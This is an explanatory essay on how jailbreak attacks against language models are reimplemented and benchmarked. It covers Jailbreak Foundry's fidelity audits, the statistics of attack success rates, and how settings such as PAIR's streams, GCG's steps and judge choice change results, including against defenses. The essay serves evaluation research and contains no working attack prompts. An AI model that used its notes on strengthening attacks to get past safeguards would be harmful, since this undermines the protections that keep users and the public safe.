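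The settings didn't match completely either. GPT-4o replaced the human judges originally used for AIM, HILL and TRIAL, although Fang and colleagues describe the comparison as using the original success criteria. The gaps for these three attacks are −6.0, −4.2 and +2.0 points, respectively. If GPT-4o was stricter than AIM's human judges, the AIM code could reproduce the attack exactly and still score lower. If it was more lenient than TRIAL's, it could have hidden a fault in the TRIAL code. The gaps reflect differences between the whole tests, including the judges, so they can't establish the outcome fidelity of the code.

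The results suggest that many tests were small. Seventeen of the 30 reproduced ASRs are even-numbered whole percentages, which is what a test on 50 requests produces. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, so a single full run should give a whole percentage, but five of the seven attacks tested on it have ASRs with a decimal, such as 78.1%. Those runs probably used a subset or lost some requests to failed calls, which the toolkit leaves out of the ASR.

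If every original test and every rerun had used 50 requests, only SATA-MLM's gap would be outside its 95% margin of error. Chance alone would produce a root-mean-square gap of about 6.7 points, compared with the 8.1 observed. The table would then be compatible with mostly faithful copies, but individual attacks could still contain substantial errors. For instance, PAIR's gap of +2 points would be consistent with a true difference anywhere from −17 to +21. Some of the original papers used more requests, which would narrow the margins and make more of the gaps meaningful.

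### From one setting to ten target models

After the matched rerun, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten target models with the same AdvBench requests and a GPT-4o judge. They argue that these comparisons are credible because agreement was close in the matched settings.

A reimplementation that matches the original attack on one target model may not match it on another. EasyJailbreak's version of PAIR scored well below the original on GPT-4 and well above it on Llama 2, so testing on only one of these models would have been misleading about the other.

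Results of zero are especially hard to interpret. TAP, DeepInception and AIM all scored 0% on GPT-5.1, and half of the 30 attacks scored 0% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model may have resisted a correct attack, or the attack may have a fault that didn't matter on GPT-4o. For example, a search that stops too early can still succeed on a target that usually complies on the first attempt, but fail completely on one that takes 20. Rerunning the original code on GPT-5.1, where that code exists, would show which explanation is right.

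### Audits and traces

Fang and colleagues also made several checks that don't depend on the ASR. They audited four attacks by hand against the original repositories, using eight criteria:

- core steps
- control flow
- search and budget
- prompts
- parameters
- selection and scoring
- state, meaning what the program remembers between attempts
- additions that the original doesn't support

On each criterion, an attack earned 2 points for a faithful copy, 1 for a minor discrepancy and 0 for a mismatch. It also earned 2 if the criterion didn't apply. An attack passed only if it had no zeros on the first seven criteria and no additions that changed its behavior.

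| Attack | Audit score | ASR gap (points) | Discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 16/16 | +0.4 | Two grammar corrections, with no deduction |
| TrojFill | 15/16 | −9.5 | Added fallback code that never runs |
| ReNeLLM | 13/16 | +13.5 | Fixed temperature, different bookkeeping, unused fallbacks |
| ABJ | 12/16 | +4.9 | New default helper model, a changed success rule that matters only with non-default settings, an unused fallback |

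All four modules passed the audit, which is good evidence that they contain the main parts of the original attacks. The audit is more informative than the automated auditor's score because people compared the code with the original repository, while the automated auditor compared it mainly with another agent's plan.

The scores don't measure how much a discrepancy matters. ABJ lost one point because GPT-4o mini replaced its original helper model, which was no longer available. ReNeLLM lost one point for a fixed temperature, and TrojFill lost one for code that never runs. The first two changes could affect the attack's success, but the third can't. In Chao and colleagues' tests of PAIR, using a different attacker model changed the ASR by as much as 19 percentage points, yet that change would count as a minor discrepancy on this scale.

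TrojFill's score was nearly perfect, but its ASR was 9.5 points below the published figure. Fang and colleagues suspect the cause is how the library runs the attack and passes messages to the models, which the audit of the module didn't cover. The gap could also be due to chance. ReNeLLM's ASR was 13.5 points above its published figure. The cause has not been established there either, but it may be the fixed temperature.

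The four audited attacks all have original code, so the audit provides no evidence about the eight attacks that the agents rebuilt from papers alone. The sample covers all four search types in the paper, from single prompts to loops that use the target's replies, but leaves out the largest overshoot (SATA-MLM) and the two largest shortfalls (ISA and SCP).

For Past Tense, Fang and colleagues compared paired traces, which are records of what the original and rebuilt programs did on the same request. They used three JailbreakBench requests and allowed up to 20 rewordings for each:

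| Request | Original | Reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeded on attempt 1 | Succeeded on attempt 1 |
| 2 | Succeeded on attempt 1 | Succeeded on attempt 3 |
| 3 | Failed after 20 attempts | Failed after 20 attempts |

The traces show that both programs retry after a failure, stop at the first success and give up after 20 attempts. An ASR can't show these behaviors directly. The matching outcomes on the three requests are weaker evidence, because two attacks that each succeed on 85% of requests, independently of each other, would agree on all three about 41% of the time. Three requests are also too few to show whether the reimplementation generally needs more attempts.

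Researchers examined 50 prompts for QueryAttack, which rewrites a request as a database query, and found the intended structure in every one. Their paper introduces this check by saying that they ran the original implementation, but their conference slides present the prompts as evidence about the rebuilt module. The result is evidence about the rebuilt module only if that module produced the prompts. In that case, it shows that the query format survived, but prompts with the same structure can still differ in wording, as do the paper's two examples, one from each program.

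The slides describe these checks as targeted rather than a full trace comparison for all 30 modules. The checks therefore provide evidence of procedural fidelity for six attacks, at very different depths. For the other 24, the evidence is mainly the automated audit and the ASR.

### What a sufficient check would contain

A sufficient check would run the original code and the reimplementation on the same requests and the same version of the target. A comparison with a published attack success rate can't distinguish an error in the copy from changes since publication. The developers should also choose at least one target on which the original succeeds perhaps 30% to 70% of the time, so that the success rate has room to show whether the copy is weaker or stronger.

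They need to decide in advance how large a difference they will accept. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two programs are equivalent, because a small test will miss even large errors. To claim a match within *d*, the whole 95% interval for the difference should lie between −*d* and +*d*. Suppose the two versions have the same overall ASR but disagree on a share ψ of the requests. The number of requests must then be at least

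$$n \ge \frac{1.96^2\,\psi}{d^2}$$

If a reimplementation and the original attack give different results on 20% of requests, showing that their success rates agree within 10 points requires at least 77 requests, and within 5 points at least 308. These minimums assume a measured difference of exactly zero, which will rarely occur. JailbreakBench's 100 requests could therefore support a claim of agreement within 10 points but not within 5.

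The original judge should score responses from both the original attack and the copy, and a second judge or human labelers should then score the same responses. Attacks that involve random choices need several runs. If the developers repair the copy, they should investigate success rates above the original's as carefully as those below it, then test the final version on requests they didn't use during the repair.

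For procedural fidelity, the most useful test would compare traces with the randomness removed. With PAIR or TAP, it could work as follows:

1. Run the original program and record every message it sends to the attacker model, the target and the judge, along with every reply.
2. Run the reimplementation, but answer its calls with the recorded replies instead of contacting the models.
3. Compare each new message, score and stopping decision with the recording.
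4. At the first difference, find its cause and decide whether it is a bug or an intended change.

Because both programs receive identical replies, a different prompt or an extra round can't be due to chance. The comparison would catch a dropped line in the attacker's instructions, a wrong scoring threshold or pruning in the wrong order, even if none of these changed the ASR on the chosen target. The recordings should include refusals, malformed replies and searches that run out of budget, since mistakes in retry and stopping rules show up only there. For GCG, the developers can fix the random seed and compare the token IDs, candidate suffixes and losses at each step, allowing for small rounding differences.

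Developers can't test an attack this way without its original code, but they can still ask the authors about missing details and compare their version with any example prompts, query counts and partial results in the paper. A good match on all of these would suggest that the reimplementation is consistent with the published description, though the original program might have done something different.

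## Default settings, tuning effort and who is responsible

A reimplementation can pass all of these tests and still be a weak baseline. A faithful copy keeps the original settings, which the attack's developers chose for the target models and budgets they had at the time, often in 2023. On another model, those settings may give a much lower ASR than the attack could reach. Researchers also weaken the baseline when they cut the attack's budget to save money, or when they tune their own method for weeks but run the older attack once with its defaults.

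### Defaults and the models they suit

GCG and AutoDAN optimize for target replies that usually come with the dataset, and Beyer and colleagues note that nearly all of these replies follow one stock pattern. A model that would naturally phrase its agreement differently is harder to push towards that pattern, so it looks more resistant than it is. Sampling an agreeing reply from the model under attack would probably be a fairer default, but the attack would then differ from the published one.

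A defense can benefit from the same default. Mazeika and colleagues trained the R2D2 model to refuse requests with GCG suffixes, which they kept updating during training. GCG had an ASR of 5.9% on R2D2 and 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 gave less protection against PAIR and TAP. Beyer and colleagues link this to the target replies, which PAIR hardly relies on, while Mazeika and colleagues point more generally to the differences between these attacks and GCG. Running GCG with new target replies would help show which explanation is right.

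Reasoning models create a newer problem because they write out their reasoning before they answer, so HarmBench's standard limit of 512 tokens would often cut the reply off before the answer began. A working attack could then count as a failure because the judge never received the answer. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) allowed such models up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning and another 1,024 for the answer.

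A default can also give an attack more compute than it needs. Researchers usually run GCG with its full number of steps, which makes it look slow and compute-intensive next to newer attacks. Beyer and colleagues found that it reaches a substantial ASR with far fewer steps. A paper that compares only total compute may therefore credit a new attack with an efficiency gain that GCG could have matched by stopping sooner.

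In *Bag of Tricks*, Xu, Liu and Liu (2024) studied such settings in 354 experiments that took about 55,000 GPU hours. Their benchmark, JailTrickBench, used models from 2023 and 2024. Longer GCG suffixes raised the attack success rate until it leveled off. The chat template and a safety system prompt also had large effects.

They found that stronger attacker models made attacks more effective. But Chao and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 did worse than the smaller Vicuna as the attacker in PAIR. Both results may be right, since the best attacker can depend on the target, the instructions and the version of each model. A toolkit developer therefore can't assume that a more capable attacker model will improve an attack.

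Xu and colleagues also list the number of queries each original attack used, giving 500 for GCG, 60 for PAIR, 400 for TAP and 3 for PAP. The list shows how easily a setting can lose its meaning when copied. GCG's 500 are optimization steps, each of which tests 512 candidates. PAP's 3 probably refers to the three-trial test by Zeng and colleagues, in which each trial could use 40 prompts. Anyone who took the number literally would run PAP with 3 prompts per request instead of up to 120.

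### Tuning only the new method

Suppose a researcher tries ten configurations of a new attack on the same 50 requests and reports the best result, and that all ten have a true ASR of 50%. Each measured ASR has a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The highest of ten independent results lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the researcher can expect to report about 61%.

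For *k* equally strong configurations with true success rate *p*, each tested on *n* requests, the expected best result is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }k]\approx p+e_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *e<sub>k</sub>* is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. With a true ASR of 50%, this gives:

| Configurations tried | Expected best ASR, 50 requests | Expected best ASR, 200 requests |
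|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 54% |
| 10 | 61% | 55% |
| 50 | 66% | 58% |

If the researcher runs an equally strong baseline once, the new attack will appear to lead by 11 points on average. The lead is smaller if the same requests are hard for every configuration, because the configurations' results are then correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of ten falls to about 58%.

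Part of the gain from tuning an attack is real, because some configurations work better than others, and part is luck. Testing the chosen configuration on new requests removes the part due to luck, but the tuned attack still has an advantage over an untuned baseline, which might have improved just as much with the same effort.

HarmBench (Mazeika et al.) forbids researchers to tune attacks or defenses on the test requests, or on requests with the same meaning. The ban on requests with the same meaning matters because a reworded test request would reveal almost as much as the original.

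Mazeika and colleagues also forbid optimizing an attack against the classifier that computes the final score. On their labeled responses, the separate validation classifier made 51 errors and the final one made 41, with 26 in common. If the errors were independent and the set had 600 responses, only three or four would overlap. They consider the classifiers distinct enough, but about half of the validation classifier's errors would carry over to the final score, so an attack can gain by exploiting them.

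These rules protect the test set, but they don't require anyone to tune the older attacks. A researcher could follow them and still spend a month tuning a new attack on the 100 validation requests, then compare it with an untuned copy of PAIR.

### PAIR's settings in three defense papers

Papers that propose defenses often run several attacks against several defenses, which makes cheaper settings attractive. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, trained a short prefix for the developer to add to each user's prompt. Their main comparison covers five attacks, two models and eight conditions (seven defenses and no defense), for a total of 80 results. Kim and colleagues tested SafeRemind, a defense that inserts safety reminders into a model's reasoning. Both papers list their attack settings:

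| Setting | Original attack | Mo and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR's attacker model | Vicuna 13B | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B |
| PAIR's judge during the search | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
| PAIR's streams | 20 | Not listed | 20 |
| PAIR's rounds per stream | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| GCG's steps | 500 | 100 | 500 |

The column for the original attack gives PAIR's first version, from 2023.

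Mo and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge, a substitution that nearly disabled TAP in Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, but their versions of PAIR and TAP still had higher ASRs than earlier papers reported. On Llama 2 7B without a defense, their PAIR reached 60%, compared with 10% in the original paper, and their TAP reached 47%, compared with the 4% Mehrotra and colleagues measured. The reason isn't clear, although GPT-4 may have been a better attacker. To judge whether a changed attack is weaker, readers therefore need its ASR on the undefended model as well as a list of its settings.

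A high ASR on the undefended model doesn't show that the attack is strong enough to test the defense. With Mo and colleagues' prefix, PAIR's ASR on Llama 2 fell to 1%. A search may need many more attempts against a defended model than an undefended one, so a small budget could limit the attack only when the defense is present. Rerunning PAIR on the defended model with two or three times the budget would test this. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the defense could make it less effective.

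Two other entries in their list could mislead someone who copies it. They give TAP five iterations and a depth of 10, although TAP's depth is its number of iterations. Their AutoDAN is a gradient-based method from a different group than Liu and colleagues, whose genetic search has the same name, so its results don't belong in a comparison of AutoDAN reimplementations.

A second defense paper from 2024 ran PAIR with five streams of five rounds, or at most 25 target queries per request instead of 60. It also cut TAP's width and depth from 10 to 5, leaving about a quarter of the queries. Besides lowering the total, the change to PAIR replaced streams with extra rounds, which are a poor substitute because Chao and colleagues found that most successes came in the first two rounds.

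As an invented example, suppose each stream independently has a 10% chance of success within three rounds. At least one of twenty streams would succeed on 88% of requests. If two more rounds raised each stream's chance to 12%, at least one of five streams would succeed on only 47%. Real streams on the same request are not independent, so the difference would probably be smaller, but the twenty shorter streams should still succeed more often.

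Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's code and kept the original size of PAIR's search and the original number of GCG steps. Their main change was to replace Mixtral 8x7B, which HarmBench had used in place of closed models, with the smaller Mistral 7B in every helper role. Each substitution has a sensible reason, such as lower cost or a uniform test. But a reader who sees that a paper used HarmBench's PAIR could easily assume that it also used HarmBench's helper models.

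They also created all their PAIR, GCG and AutoDAN prompts against one target, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. On any other model, these prompts test only whether the attack transfers. Even on the DeepSeek model, prompts written before the defense was in place aren't adapted to it. This is a reasonable test of an attacker who can't query the defended system, but most chatbot users can.

Kim and colleagues also changed the numerical precision, running the attacks at 16 bits and generating the target's responses at 4 bits because of limited resources. In Beyer and colleagues' GCG test on Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR was 77% at 16 bits and 71% at 8 bits. This suggests that precision could affect the result, but with 100 requests, the difference could also be due to chance.

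None of this shows that either defense would fail against the original attacks. The published results apply to the versions the researchers ran, and a short label such as "PAIR, 5 rounds, GPT-4 attacker" would make that clear.

### Equal budgets and original settings

Researchers have to choose a unit of measurement before they can give two attacks the same budget. Beyer and colleagues estimate how much compute GCG and PAIR use per request, with default settings and 500-token replies.

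| Cost per request | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from the target | 1 | Up to 60 |
| Prompts from an attacker model | 0 | Up to 60 |
| Judge calls | 1 | Up to 60 |
| Forward passes, without the judge | 256,000 | Up to 60,000 |
| Backward passes | 500 | 0 |

GCG produces fewer replies that the target's owner could notice, but PAIR uses fewer forward passes. The computation per forward pass also varies, because PAIR's attacker may be much larger than the target, and a pass over a long prompt takes more computation than one that adds a single token.

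Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either a fixed budget or a fixed success rate. The better attack is then the one that achieves a higher success rate within that budget, or reaches that success rate with a smaller budget. If both budget and success rate differ, the comparison is clear only when one attack is at least as good on every measure.

The AdversariaLLM toolkit records the number of queries, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations for every attack. Elapsed time, unlike the operation count, depends on the hardware. The query count doesn't account for the size of the model. *AdversariaLLM* defines a query as one forward pass, whereas Chao and colleagues count a prompt and its whole reply as one query. A 500-token reply could therefore count as 500 queries or as one, so a paper has to specify which definition it uses.

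The toolkit also separates the compute used to find a prompt from the compute used to sample replies to it. Best-of-N uses little compute to find a prompt and a lot to sample replies, while GCG does the reverse. A single total would hide this difference, which matters to an attacker who can run an open model at home but can send only a few messages to the real target.

By default, AdversariaLLM evaluates the attack at every step, so one long run gives the ASR at every smaller budget, and researchers can compare two attacks at the same budget without rerunning either. This works well for GCG, whose early steps are the same regardless of run length, but less well for an attack that would organize its search differently if it had fewer queries, for example by using fewer streams.

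Fang and colleagues instead ran each attack in Jailbreak Foundry with the settings from its own paper, because a common budget could make a method work differently than intended. They also plotted ASR against the average number of tokens per query. PAIR and GTA had high success rates but used far more tokens, while ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR were competitive with far fewer. The plot has one point for each attack, so it doesn't show how PAIR would do with ReNeLLM's token budget.

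The right settings depend on what the researchers want to know:

| Question | Suitable settings |
|---|---|
| Does the new code reproduce the published attack? | The original paper's settings |
| Which attack achieves more with the same resources? | An equal budget, with each attack tuned to use it well |
| Does a defense withstand a determined attacker? | Settings tuned to the defended model, with a budget large enough for the ASR to level off |

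Jailbreak Foundry's benchmark tests the published configurations on ten models, including newer ones, with the same settings as its matched rerun. On GPT-4, attacks that use the target's replies to guide a search had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that sample many independent variants. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with guided searches averaging 26.8% and sampling 50.9%.

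Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps more on some models than on others. Old settings could also contribute to the reversal, since the guided searches include PAIR and TAP, whose budgets and instructions date from 2023. The two groups of attacks disguise their requests in different ways, which could affect the averages too. Tuning the guided searches on GPT-5.1 would show how much of the reversal comes from the method and how much from its defaults.

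### Lessons from image classifiers and language modeling

Research on image classifiers had the same problem earlier. Attacks on them make tiny changes to a picture so that the model mislabels it. Beyer and colleagues blame faulty evaluations for part of the field's slow progress on defenses, because the results often made it hard to tell which defenses worked.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) gives advice that also applies well to jailbreak attacks. Researchers should report their attack settings, check that the attack has had enough steps to converge, and adapt it to the defense. They should also check that a larger budget leads to more successes, since an attack that fails this test is probably broken. Mazeika and colleagues made a check of this kind on R2D2 by plotting GCG's loss and ASR against the number of steps. The loss never became low, so a short run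 is unlikely to explain the low ASR.

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. They tested more than 50 published models, and in all but one case accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. Fixed settings worked because the attacks were strong from the start and adjust themselves as they run. Freezing PAIR's 2023 defaults would also make tests consistent, but it wouldn't make the attack strong.

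A jailbreak version of AutoAttack would also accumulate the judge's false positives, because a success by any one attack would count. *AdversariaLLM* notes that image attacks have a natural common budget, the size of the change to the picture, while jailbreak prompts have no equivalent. A fixed set of jailbreaks would need a stated resource limit, a good judge and regular retuning for new models.

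Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retuned several kinds of language model with the same automatic search, and a well-tuned standard LSTM, an older design, did better than more recent ones. Much of the apparent progress in language modeling had come from unequal tuning. This doesn't prove that the same is true of jailbreaks, but researchers who develop attacks also gain more from improving their own method than from improving the baseline they want to beat.

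### Who should do the work

Attack authors know which settings matter, so an hour of their time can save many other groups days of guesswork. They can release code, provide working defaults, and explain how to adjust them for a new target. Jailbreak Foundry's builds of five attacks were much stronger when the agents could read the original code. Beyer and colleagues similarly argue that when authors test on their own small selection of requests, they save computing time, but later researchers have to rerun every baseline on the same selection.

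Authors can't foresee every future model and may have good reasons not to release everything. Fang and colleagues warn that making attacks easier to run can also help people misuse them. This risk is a stronger reason to withhold working prompts or a fine-tuned attacker model than to withhold budgets, stopping rules and response limits, which authors can usually publish with little added risk.

The main reason to hold toolkit maintainers responsible is that one bad default in a popular toolkit can affect every paper that uses it. Maintainers should list how their code differs from the original, test it after each change, and number their releases so that later readers can find the version a paper used. Fang and colleagues plan versioned releases with regression tests, which check that an update hasn't changed earlier results.

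Maintainers could also warn users who change an attack's settings. JudgeZoo, the judging package released with AdversariaLLM, already warns users when their judge differs from the setup in earlier work. A toolkit could similarly warn users who replace PAIR's judge or reduce its number of streams, and save that information with the results.

HarmBench shows two other ways to avoid publishing a misleadingly weak baseline. Mazeika and colleagues modified two older attacks, Zero-Shot and Stochastic Few-Shot, to improve their performance in the new tests. They left out another attack because its released code worked poorly beyond a few target tokens. Leaving an attack out is often better than printing a near-zero ASR that other papers will copy. But improving some attacks and running others as released means the toolkit's attacks haven't all been tuned equally.

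Beyer and colleagues point out that academic careers offer little reward for maintaining such software, and report that researchers avoid toolkits they find rigid, unreliable or hard to understand. It would be unrealistic to expect a few maintainers to tune every attack for every new model.

Researchers who use a baseline in a paper have the clearest duty, because they choose the comparison and benefit from the result. If they claim that a new attack is stronger, they should put similar effort into tuning the old one. They should try the same number of configurations for each attack, using the same tuning requests and the same judge, then test the best configuration of each on new requests. The count should include the informal trials that went into developing the new method, which papers rarely report.

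The number of queries needed is a serious objection to tuning baselines. Testing ten configurations of PAIR on 50 requests could take 30,000 target queries, plus as many calls to the attacker model and the judge. A small group could tune on fewer requests, stop weak configurations early, or adjust only the settings most likely to matter. If it can't manage even that, it can still report that it used the baseline's defaults and make a weaker claim.

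Another objection is that a tuned baseline is no longer the published attack, so its results can't be compared directly with those in earlier papers. Reporting results with both the original and tuned settings addresses this. The original settings show whether the code works as expected, and the tuned settings show whether the new method is really better than the baseline.

Reviewers can't rerun the experiments, and Fang and colleagues cite findings that peer review is too slow and coarse to catch reproducibility failures reliably. But reviewers can ask for a short table with the source and version of each baseline, every changed setting, the number of configurations tried for each method, and the ASR on an undefended model beside the published figure. If that ASR is far below the published figure, reviewers would have good reason to ask for another run before accepting the paper.

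Beyer and colleagues also present the opposing view that machine learning has kept advancing despite noisy and flawed measurements. This argument is reasonable for random error, which affects all methods and tends to average out over many papers, but weak for unequal tuning, which favors the new method almost every time.

A weak baseline does more harm in a defense paper than in an attack paper. If researchers undertune an old attack, they exaggerate how much their new one improves on it, but the new attack still works. If they test a defense with the same weak attack, they may conclude that a model is safe when someone with a larger budget could break it. Researchers who propose a defense should therefore tune the attacks against it, even when that takes more effort than building the defense did.
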